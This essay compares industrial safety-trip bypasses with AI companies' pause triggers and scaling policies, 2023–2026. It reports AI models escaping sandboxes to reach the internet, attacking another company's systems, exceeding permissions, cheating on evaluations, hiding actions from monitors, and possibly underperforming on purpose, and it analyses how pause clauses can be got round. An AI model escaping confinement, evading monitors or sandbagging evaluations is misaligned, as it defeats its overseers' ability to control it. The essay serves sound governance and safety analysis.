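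Repair work can weaken a trip even when most of it remains in service. Suppose a trip acts when at least two of its three sensors detect a dangerous condition, and each sensor independently misses one demand in 100. The sensors then fail to trip the plant about three times in 10,000 demands. If a technician forces one sensor to read normal, both of the others must work, and the failure rate rises to about two in 100. ONR advises plants not to use a bypass that requires every remaining channel to work. If the technician instead sets the sensor under repair to its tripped state, either of the others can trip the plant. This keeps the protection strong but produces more false trips.

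### Letting protection finish its work

American nuclear regulations also address the interruption of a trip after it has begun to act, which rules about bypasses do not cover. The NRC's *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety* notes that the regulations incorporate the 1991 edition of IEEE 603, an engineering standard for reactor safety systems. The standard requires a protective action to continue to completion once it has started, and an operator must act deliberately to return the system to normal.

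This requirement prevents equipment from stopping too early. If falling pressure starts the emergency pumps and the pressure then recovers briefly, the pumps should not stop automatically. Engineers disagreed over how broadly the requirement applied. *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action* (Heil, 1986) recounts that people voting on the 1980 edition asked whether it still allowed control actions such as stopping a system automatically. The committee revised the text to clarify this.

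Under a similar ONR rule, the valves and other devices that carry out a trip should not reset themselves when the reading returns to normal. Someone should have to reset them by hand, under a controlled procedure, with a record of what caused the trip.

Neither rule would have stopped the Three Mile Island crew, because Frederick cut the flow deliberately. Requiring deliberate action protects against a flickering sensor, but not against a confident operator who is mistaken. After the accident, the NRC's bulletins required a minimum running time and a margin to boiling before operators could cut the flow.

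ONR distrusts overrides more than any other way of suspending protection, because an override is normally safe only if the operator has judged the plant correctly. It says nobody should be able to override the systems that shut a reactor down or keep it shut down. It allows an override of cooling systems only after a demonstration that nothing else would avoid more severe consequences. The Three Mile Island crew thought they were avoiding a more severe consequence, so the value of this rule depends on what counts as a demonstration. The NRC's margin to boiling is a better test than a crew's conviction because the crew can measure it.

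### Protections that are out of service together

At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal in December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate and started a reaction that sent a cloud of toxic gas over the city. Managers had shut down the refrigeration that could have slowed the reaction. The scrubber for neutralising escaping gas was on standby, and the flare for burning it was missing a section of pipe. Each outage could seem tolerable to someone who assumed the other protections were available. If three independent protections each fail one time in ten when needed, all three fail together one time in 1,000. With one out of service, the figure rises to one in 100, with two it rises to one in ten, and with all three there is no protection left. Someone who approved each outage separately could have seen a tenfold increase in risk each time and missed that the total had grown a thousandfold.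 Bhopal was worse than this calculation suggests, because the scrubber and the flare were too small for a release of that size even when working.

An American alumina plant lost three protections in the same way in 1999. AIChE's *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* (2019) describes a process in which hot slurry tended to solidify if it stopped moving. To push the slurry harder, operators ran the pressure control by hand and had bypassed the high-pressure interlock. Staff had also disabled relief valves that leaked. When part of the plant lost electrical power but the steam supply continued, the pressure rose until a vessel ruptured. The explosion and hot caustic liquid injured 29 people.

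The protections at the alumina plant were hardly independent, since two of them had been defeated for the same reason, to keep the slurry moving. *A Practical Approach to Preventing Systematic Error* (Roche and Summers, 2019) describes a similar problem in maintenance, where poor procedures or unclear responsibilities can disable several protections that look independent on an engineering drawing. Multiplying their failure rates then makes the plant look much safer than it is.

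The rules are less firm about simultaneous bypasses than about single ones. The IEC text only suggests that designers consider limiting how many bypasses can be active at once. Port Arthur built a database that shows operators which other protections the hazard study relied on, so they can check that these are working before they bypass one. That check would have been useful at Bhopal, but someone would still have needed the authority to stop the plant when too few protections remained.

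### Normalised deviance and the drift towards danger

AIChE warns that bypasses with no visible ill effect can lead to "normalization of deviation". The idea comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the 1986 space shuttle accident, which calls it the normalisation of deviance. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. Engineers examined the damage, judged it an acceptable risk and kept flying. Each safe return made further damage easier to accept, until the seals failed during a launch in cold weather and the shuttle was destroyed.

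The engineers Vaughan studied were following NASA's procedures for reviewing problems, not simply breaking rules, and through those reviews they gradually made an abnormal condition officially acceptable. Her theory therefore differs from the everyday idea that people get careless when nothing goes wrong.

The hot drain pipe at Three Mile Island fits the broad pattern well. Crews had tolerated temperatures above the written limit for so long that a hotter reading did not alarm them. Bayer fits in part. Operators were used to bypassing the interlock because starting the feed a few degrees early had repeatedly done no harm. But that doesn't explain why they put residue into a cold, nearly empty vessel, which was not their usual practice. And unlike the shuttle engineers, they had no formal review that approved each departure.

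Vaughan's theory fits the gauge at Buncefield better than the switch. Roche and Summers report that the gauge had stuck 14 times in the three and a half months before the explosion, and the site kept using it. The switch had no such history because nobody knew it was disabled. The theory also fits Sterigenics poorly. The supervisor approved the bypass because he misunderstood the gas washes, and there is no evidence that years of harmless bypasses had reassured him.

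Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, focused on pressure rather than habit. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he described work as bounded by three limits: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Managers cut costs to avoid the first, and workers save effort to avoid the second. Both tend to move work towards the safety limit, which is usually harder to see.

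Backup protection makes that limit even harder to find, because a worker who removes one of several protections sees no immediate change. Someone else may also be relying on the same protection to make another shortcut safe. Rasmussen therefore expected protections to decay over time wherever pressure for efficiency prevailed.

His account fits Formosa better than Vaughan's does. The company had cut the group leaders who helped control bypasses, and checking with a colleague took the operator extra effort. His account also fits the alumina plant and Rotterdam, where restarting quickly avoided a shutdown of the whole unit, and Bayer, where bypassing the interlock was easier than fixing the heater.

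The wish to save money or effort does much less to explain the decision to cut back cooling at Three Mile Island, where Frederick was following his training. The missing padlock at Buncefield also came from ignorance, although staff at a busy site may have had less time to correct it.

Rotterdam also doesn't fit neatly with the idea of a steady drift toward danger, because the company's timer made the plant safer, even though the old switches let operators undo the improvement. Rasmussen's model allows for such counter-pressure, which makes it hard to test. After an accident, almost any earlier cost cut or shortcut looks like drift, while improvements at the same plant are easy to forget. A fair test would track the number and length of bypasses over several years at many plants, including plants that had no accidents.

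### Missing counts and hindsight

Such figures are scarce. Deshpande says plants often bypass their trips during tests, start-ups and instrument failures, but gives no rate. Elliott recommends reporting the number and duration of bypasses, but gives no figures either. Many companies must have the raw data in their permits and logs. Even a carefully kept log would omit a bypass that nobody reported, such as one made with an air hose. Calculating *b* would also require a matching count of demands.

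Without those counts, the accidents are weak evidence of how often bypassing leads to disaster. Suppose plants bypass 1,000 trips for a week each, and each trip faces one random demand a year. About 20 of the bypasses would coincide with a demand. Other protections might prevent an accident in most of these cases, and perhaps one would end in an explosion and a public inquiry. The inquiry would describe that bypass in detail, while the other 999 would go unrecorded outside the plants.

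The cases also come from a search for accidents with defeated protection, so they can't show what share of all industrial accidents involves a bypass. They can still establish how a particular protection failed and whether it would have worked.

The same problem weakens checklists based on past disasters or tested against them. Roche and Summers checked published accounts of Buncefield against a list of 61 human factors in maintenance and found 28 of the negative ones. Their list is a reasonable guide to what a manager should look for. But they did not apply it to a similar depot that had never exploded, and such a depot might have scored just as badly.

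Knowing how events ended also affects judgements about the people involved. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave readers accounts of unfamiliar events. Those he told of a particular outcome thought it had been more likely than other readers did. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey similarly found in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) that people rated the same decision as worse when it turned out badly, even though the decision-maker had the same information.

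Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island come close to a natural example, because both crews made much the same decision about injection. An engineer at the reactor's supplier thought the Davis-Besse operators had responded correctly for their training in what proved a harmless event, while investigators called the decision the fundamental cause of the destructive accident at Three Mile Island. The comparison is imperfect because the NRC's regional office had also objected to the Davis-Besse decision, and the Three Mile Island crew missed warnings for much longer.

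In 1986, the IAEA's advisory group put most of the blame for Chernobyl on the operators. In 1992, with more information about the reactor's design, it accepted that some of the actions it had treated as violations were within the plant's rules.

Whether a protection would have worked depends on quantities such as flow and temperature, so it is less a matter of blame. Anyone can compare the leak at Three Mile Island with the capacity of its pumps, for example. But answering also requires knowing how the plant behaves. Inserting control rods did not always reduce power in the Chernobyl reactor, and anyone who assumes that it did will think bypassing the turbine trip was disastrous.

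## AI pause triggers from 2023 to 2026: rewritten, disputed and acted on

Regulators and standards bodies write most of the rules on bypassing a safety trip, but AI developers write their own pause triggers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve company policies. Eight had conditions for halting development and nine for halting release. California now requires large developers to publish such a policy and comply with it, but lets them define the thresholds.

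Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first of these policies in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The revisions removed its original promise to pause.

### From a promise to pause to a conditional delay

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous microbes. It put its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

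The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. Staff would test a model every three months and each time the effective computing power used to train it grew fourfold. The company designed the tests to trip early, aiming for a sixfold margin in computing power before a model became dangerous.

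If a model tripped a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, staff could write a new test, update the policy and resume training. Otherwise training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of its scaling policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies. In May 2025, the summary at the front of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the original version as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

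Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such general commitment. Anthropic promises to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay as needed to make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, and Anthropic will delay until its own match them.

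If Anthropic and one careless rival both have highly capable models, neither situation applies, so Anthropic has no obligation to delay. Under the 2023 text, it would have had to pause if its own safeguards were not ready, whatever the rival was doing.

Anthropic loosened its position on competitors in stages. In 2023 it refused to count other companies' models when judging the risk of its own, and said this was to avoid a race to the bottom. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would have consulted governments before invoking it. In October 2024 it added a much broader clause that allowed it to lower its safeguards if another leading developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press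 the American government to regulate.

The 2026 version reversed the starting point, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals had none. It now starts from weaker ones and promises stronger ones only if rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead.

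OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, included a similar clause when it revised its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

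### Earlier changes, some close to a release

Anthropic (2026) lists on its policy updates page the lapses it found in 2024, after a year under the first version of its policy. It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new policy extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed work. Its tests in one field had also not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and the new policy dropped the margin because the science could not support a precise figure. Anthropic thought the lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for disclosing them, but it responded to both by relaxing the rule.

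The same revision changed the threshold for self-copying. A model that reached it would no longer automatically need level 3 safeguards. Instead, staff would test it further and speed up their preparations.

The first policy had also committed Anthropic to define its tests for level 4 before training a level 3 model. The company dropped that commitment on 31 March 2025, shortly before it fell due, and activated level 3 safeguards for the first time in May. It argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and in the same revision it added a higher threshold for help with state weapons programmes.

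On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its level 3 security had to withstand. It had already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under the level 3 standard. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly affected it. The argument is plausible, but the change came so close to the release that it is hard to tell whether Anthropic was correcting a mistake in the standard or weakening it so that it could release the model.

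OpenAI published its April 2025 framework one day before it released two new models, o3 and o4-mini. It was revising the framework again in the summer of 2026, two weeks before it released GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the rewrite followed signs that Astra was nearing OpenAI's highest cyber threshold. The rewrite did not obviously loosen the rules, since the new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. News coverage in late October still used the April 2025 definition of the highest cyber threshold, so OpenAI does not seem to have changed it to accommodate Astra.

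### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 was that one company's pause could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet. In 2023 it had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fear of a race to the bottom.

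In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

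Anthropic also blamed the political climate, because governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. It doubted that one company could meet the requirements at higher levels. RAND, an American research institute, had said that meeting its top standard for protecting a model from theft was "currently not possible".

This last reason is the weakest defence of dropping the pause, because the 2023 commitment covered exactly the case of a company that could not put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic had found that the trigger might stop it, perhaps for years, and decided that stopping would do more harm than good. That may be a sound judgement about competition, but it means that the company was no longer willing to do what it had promised.

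Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred that Anthropic drop the commitment openly rather than make a promise it would not keep. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. In place of the commitment, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. It did not weaken any safeguard already in use.

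But a pause would have been a credible sign that the company thought the danger was serious, and they doubt that a worrying risk report would get the same reaction. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They fear that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own commitments without adding any of the new reporting.

The critics worried more about trust in the company than about the new policy's merits. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected their arguments in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), on his blog thezvi. He thinks Anthropic was right to admit that it would not keep its promises, but that people had relied on them and the company should face consequences for breaking them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company.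 He also called it unworkable and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, objected that a commitment matters only if people can rely on it when circumstances become unfavourable. He said Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary promises at a time when governments were more willing to consider firm regulation.

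Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, disputed parts of this but accepted much of it. He said that in 2023 and 2024 the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement. He also said that staff could read early discussions of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic published a version that still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models.

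Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it could not back out of its commitments. He added that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The 2023 text doesn't support "always", because although it let the board revise the policy, its only exception based on someone else's conduct was for an extreme emergency. Anthropic added the broader clause thirteen months later.

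Anthropic can therefore fairly claim that its pause was conditional from October 2024, but not that it was conditional on rivals' behaviour from the start. The critics are right about the impression it gave, though several of them also think the new policy is more honest.

Some of the disagreement is about how a warning should work. Semafor described the old arrangement as a binary trigger: crossing a threshold would stop training unless Anthropic could be sure the model was safe. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new reports but worried that, without such a trigger, the danger could rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

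### A moving threshold for automated research

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining when AI begins to take over AI research, and it changed its definition three times in the first seven months of 2026. It cares about this threshold because models that speed up AI development could bring on every other danger sooner.

| Version | When Anthropic would consider the threshold crossed |
|---|---|
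| 2.1, March 2025 | A model could fully do the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. A second, higher threshold was a dramatic acceleration of progress. |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. |
| 3.1, April 2026 | As in 3.0, but overall progress in AI abilities has to double. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. |
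| 3.4, July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. |

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level researcher threshold, but said that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced that threshold. Crossing the old one would have obliged the company to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on that risk for Opus 4.6 anyway, so the public lost less information than the change suggests. But its models had been approaching the old threshold, and the new one was much further off.

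The July version, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, addresses a harder case, in which AI tools make research much faster but something else, such as a shortage of good ideas, slows it down enough that overall progress stays steady. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it wants to detect runaway acceleration. The company acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

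Doubling is also a higher bar than it sounds. Suppose computing power and better methods together make AI training nine times more effective in a normal year. By Anthropic's definition, a doubled rate means two years of such progress in one, so training would become about 81 times more effective.

Anthropic applied this test in September 2026. In the system card released with Claude Opus 5.5, it reported no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. In a post that month on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, up from under 1 per cent in February, though humans still supervise that work.

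The two statements are compatible. If all research tasks took the same time and Claude did 26 per cent of them instantly, the other 74 per cent would still take as long as before, so research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. On this simple model, the pace would double only once Claude did half of the tasks instantly.

The real relationship is looser. Claude probably also speeds up work that people lead, which would raise the figure. But Claude takes time to do its share, some of what it leads may be extra work that nobody would otherwise have done, and research also needs computing power, which faster staff do not create. The finding is believable for September, but it offers little reassurance about the following year if the share really rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

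Anthropic made both measurements, and it used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. To decide whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic must also estimate what the pace would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

Anthropic must bring in an external reviewer only when a risk report both covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. The company defines "highly capable" by the same threshold, so the requirement applies only after it has decided that the threshold has been crossed. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request a review earlier.

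Outside testing can also give unclear results. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR called none of these figures robust, and a month earlier it had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

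The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If a company had promised to pause at 40 hours, two of the three scoring methods would have triggered the pause. Anthropic's research threshold and OpenAI's cyber thresholds don't use a time horizon, but they depend on similar tests. A model that takes a shortcut may be unable to do the task honestly, or it may have found the shortcut easier, and the score alone doesn't show which.

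### What OpenAI's Critical threshold required

Critical is the higher of the two thresholds for cyber abilities in OpenAI's framework, above High. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems with no human involved. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

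At the High level, OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release, and it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

"Specified" is a weak condition, because a company can specify a safeguard without having built it. But the framework quoted by METR also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks during development", so a written plan alone does not meet OpenAI's own rules for safely developing a Critical model. Critical sets a higher standard of protection and was never a ban on release. OpenAI judges whether it has met that standard.

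On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra would reach the Critical level. Reuters reported that the company also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later.

OpenAI released Astra with restrictions on what users could do. It started with a limited set of organisations and planned to open the model to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI had been working on the safeguards for weeks, not just during the two-day gap. But by the time it formally declared that the threshold had been crossed,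 the declaration no longer delayed anything.

By 27 October, eight weeks after the first Critical designation, OpenAI had released a second Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to all its Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and to developers. It kept the protections built for Astra and charged developers half the price of the previous Terra model. The Critical threshold no longer limits who can use such a model, so safety depends on how well the refusals and monitoring hold up.

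### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed work in 2026. OpenAI's pause in August came closest to acting on a written capability threshold. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The two-week pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

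OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two separate developments as the background, the July incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical. The second refers directly to the framework. But OpenAI did not declare the threshold crossed until September, after the pause had ended, so the rule on halting development was not formally in force during the pause. Managers seem to have chosen the pause with the threshold in mind, but the incident alone might have been enough, and the two causes are hard to separate.

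The September pause was more clearly a reaction to events. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models and internal use of those models with tools. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

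Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape and reach the internet. The company fixed these, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down agents. It said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their actions from its monitors.

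The framework arguably required this pause. It requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards while developing a Critical model, and a model reaching the internet by accident suggests that the safeguards were inadequate. But OpenAI cited the incident and the security work as its reasons for pausing. It decided when to stop and when it had done enough, and did not publish in advance a test it would have to pass before resuming.

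The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, earlier in the year. The reviewers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. Three weeks after training resumed, the reviewers said they had not verified the fixes.

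OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests. The decision was about the model's behaviour. The earlier Astra model had already crossed the Critical threshold and gone on sale, so a higher cyber score alone would not have held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

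OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) still gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before release. The shelving therefore looks more like the result of an internal standard than a reaction to one bad event. However, the standard is not a public pause trigger, because OpenAI has not stated in advance what result would block a release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

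During security tests, Anthropic's own models got into the systems of real organisations. In a post of 31 August 2026 on improving its alignment and security, the company said that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its policy did not require this, but Anthropic used its freedom to pause voluntarily, which the policy has stated explicitly since April. Version 3.0 of the policy has no cyber threshold, and no later revision up to July added one. Williams and Freund had noticed in the spring that references to cyber operations had disappeared, and guessed that Anthropic thought such attacks unlikely to be catastrophic.

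Later in the year Anthropic also delayed pretraining new advanced models for six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage, relays Anthropic's statement that the decision was unrelated to any security incident, and mentions no written threshold. Anthropic's policy would have required a delay if the company believed it had a significant lead with a highly capable model, but it has not publicly claimed to be in that position. Most likely, managers chose to slow down, perhaps to support the company's campaign for an industry-wide limit on the pace of development.

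The six-week delay is some evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.0, because it suggests that a company can drop its promise to pause and still be willing to slow down. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at real cost to itself. The delay was longer than either of OpenAI's pauses, but how much it cost Anthropic is unclear.

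In early December, OpenAI proposed capability limits that all developers would share. It said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards.

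## What the accidents imply for writing an AI pause trigger

Even if every developer accepted a shared capability limit like the one OpenAI proposed in December, the limit would need wording that still worked when a company wanted to continue. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a credible pause needs a stated trigger, a condition for ending it and someone to settle disputes. The accidents suggest how people would get round a pause that lacks these.

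### Published proposals

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune (2026) that they wanted to be able to slow down later with a third party's support, but did not want a pause. With a trigger, they would know when to slow down.

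The best-known form of pause trigger is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky explained in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place or delay the model. His example is the capability to give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. As a rough threshold, he suggested a better than 10 per cent chance of success for someone with a college education but no deep expertise, given perhaps $50,000 and six months. He also suggested leaving a buffer by acting when tests show that the capability is close.

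Karnofsky thought voluntary promises would let companies try out tests and safeguards, but that outside auditors and regulation would eventually have to back those promises.

Other proposals limit something easier to count than ability. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would cap the number of calculations used to train a model and check compliance by tracking AI chips. They accept that new development methods could weaken the cap by getting more ability from the same number of calculations. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is to temporarily require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. *AI breakout time*, written ahead of the late September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, would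 set the limit by how long a developer would need to reach a dangerous capability. It borrows this approach from the nuclear deal that aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) focuses on who can stop the work. Any worried employee could start a brief halt, but longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Process plants do the opposite, requiring more approval the longer a protection is off. If no senior person renews a halt, it lapses and the project runs again without that protection. The proposal partly remedies this by requiring technical staff to present the board with a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the work is safe, before training could resume.

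### Redefining, postponing and arguing away

A developer can defeat a trigger by redefining it, postponing it or arguing it away, and each method resembles something that happened in the accidents. These comparisons are inferences rather than findings, because none of the inquiries was about AI. The comparisons are also useful where they fail. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and concluded that finding out why a nuclear policy would not suit AI is itself a lesson.

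Redefining a pause trigger is like moving a safety trip's setpoint. Nobody formally moved a setpoint in these accidents. The nearest case is the hot drain pipe at Three Mile Island, where crews had come to regard temperatures well above the written limit as normal. Anthropic's threshold for automated research also moved further away as its models approached it, but Anthropic published the change and gave reasons, whereas nobody at Three Mile Island revised the procedure. Anthropic's change is also harder to measure. Anyone could compare the pipe's temperature with the written limit, but Anthropic's old threshold was a comparison with an entry-level researcher and the new one is a measure of overall progress, so nobody can say exactly how far the threshold moved.

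Changing a setpoint can also be an improvement. Engineers raised the minimum temperature for Bayer's treater because of what they learned about the process in early runs. A revision is more suspect when the main change is in how close the reading is to the limit.

The closest match for postponement is Bayer's flow interlock, which stayed bypassed after the work that required the bypass had ended. A test can similarly stay postponed if the developer waits for a better one, which takes longer than expected, while training continues. But nobody at Bayer seems to have decided to leave the interlock off, while a developer that postpones a test knows it is doing so. Delay is also riskier in AI training. A furnace can run for a week without its trip and probably never need it, but AI abilities tend to rise as training continues, so a developer that waits long enough will almost certainly pass the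 limit during the delay.

The Rotterdam crew assumed the flow meters were faulty, bypassed the trip and relit the burners. A developer makes much the same mistake if it treats doubt about a test as permission to proceed. The developer's doubt is harder to settle, though. The crew could have settled theirs by checking the pump, which had stopped, but AI testers have no equally simple way to find out whether a surprising score is right.

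At Three Mile Island the crew relied on a gauge that correctly showed the water level in the pressurizer but misled them about how much water was in the core. Similarly, a test score can be correct and still be a poor measure of the ability that matters, for example if a model deliberately does badly. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might train their models to do this to avoid tighter limits, although it thinks auditors could probably detect it. The cases differ in motive, since the operators had nothing to gain from misreading the level. A rule about doubtful readings would have helped at Rotterdam but not at Three Mile Island, where the crew had no doubts about the gauge. They needed a second measurement, such as the margin to boiling.

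### A 24-hour clause and how to get round it

Suppose a developer promises to "pause if the 50% time horizon reaches 24 hours". The 50% time horizon is METR's measure of the length of task that a model completes half the time. The promise seems precise because it has a number and a unit.

The clause does not specify how to score the test. Of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, only the lowest, 11.3 hours, would let the model continue. The developer could properly choose that figure, because METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. Even that estimate has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours (METR, 2026), which spans the limit. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a developer could change the result by rewording the instructions, without changing the clause.

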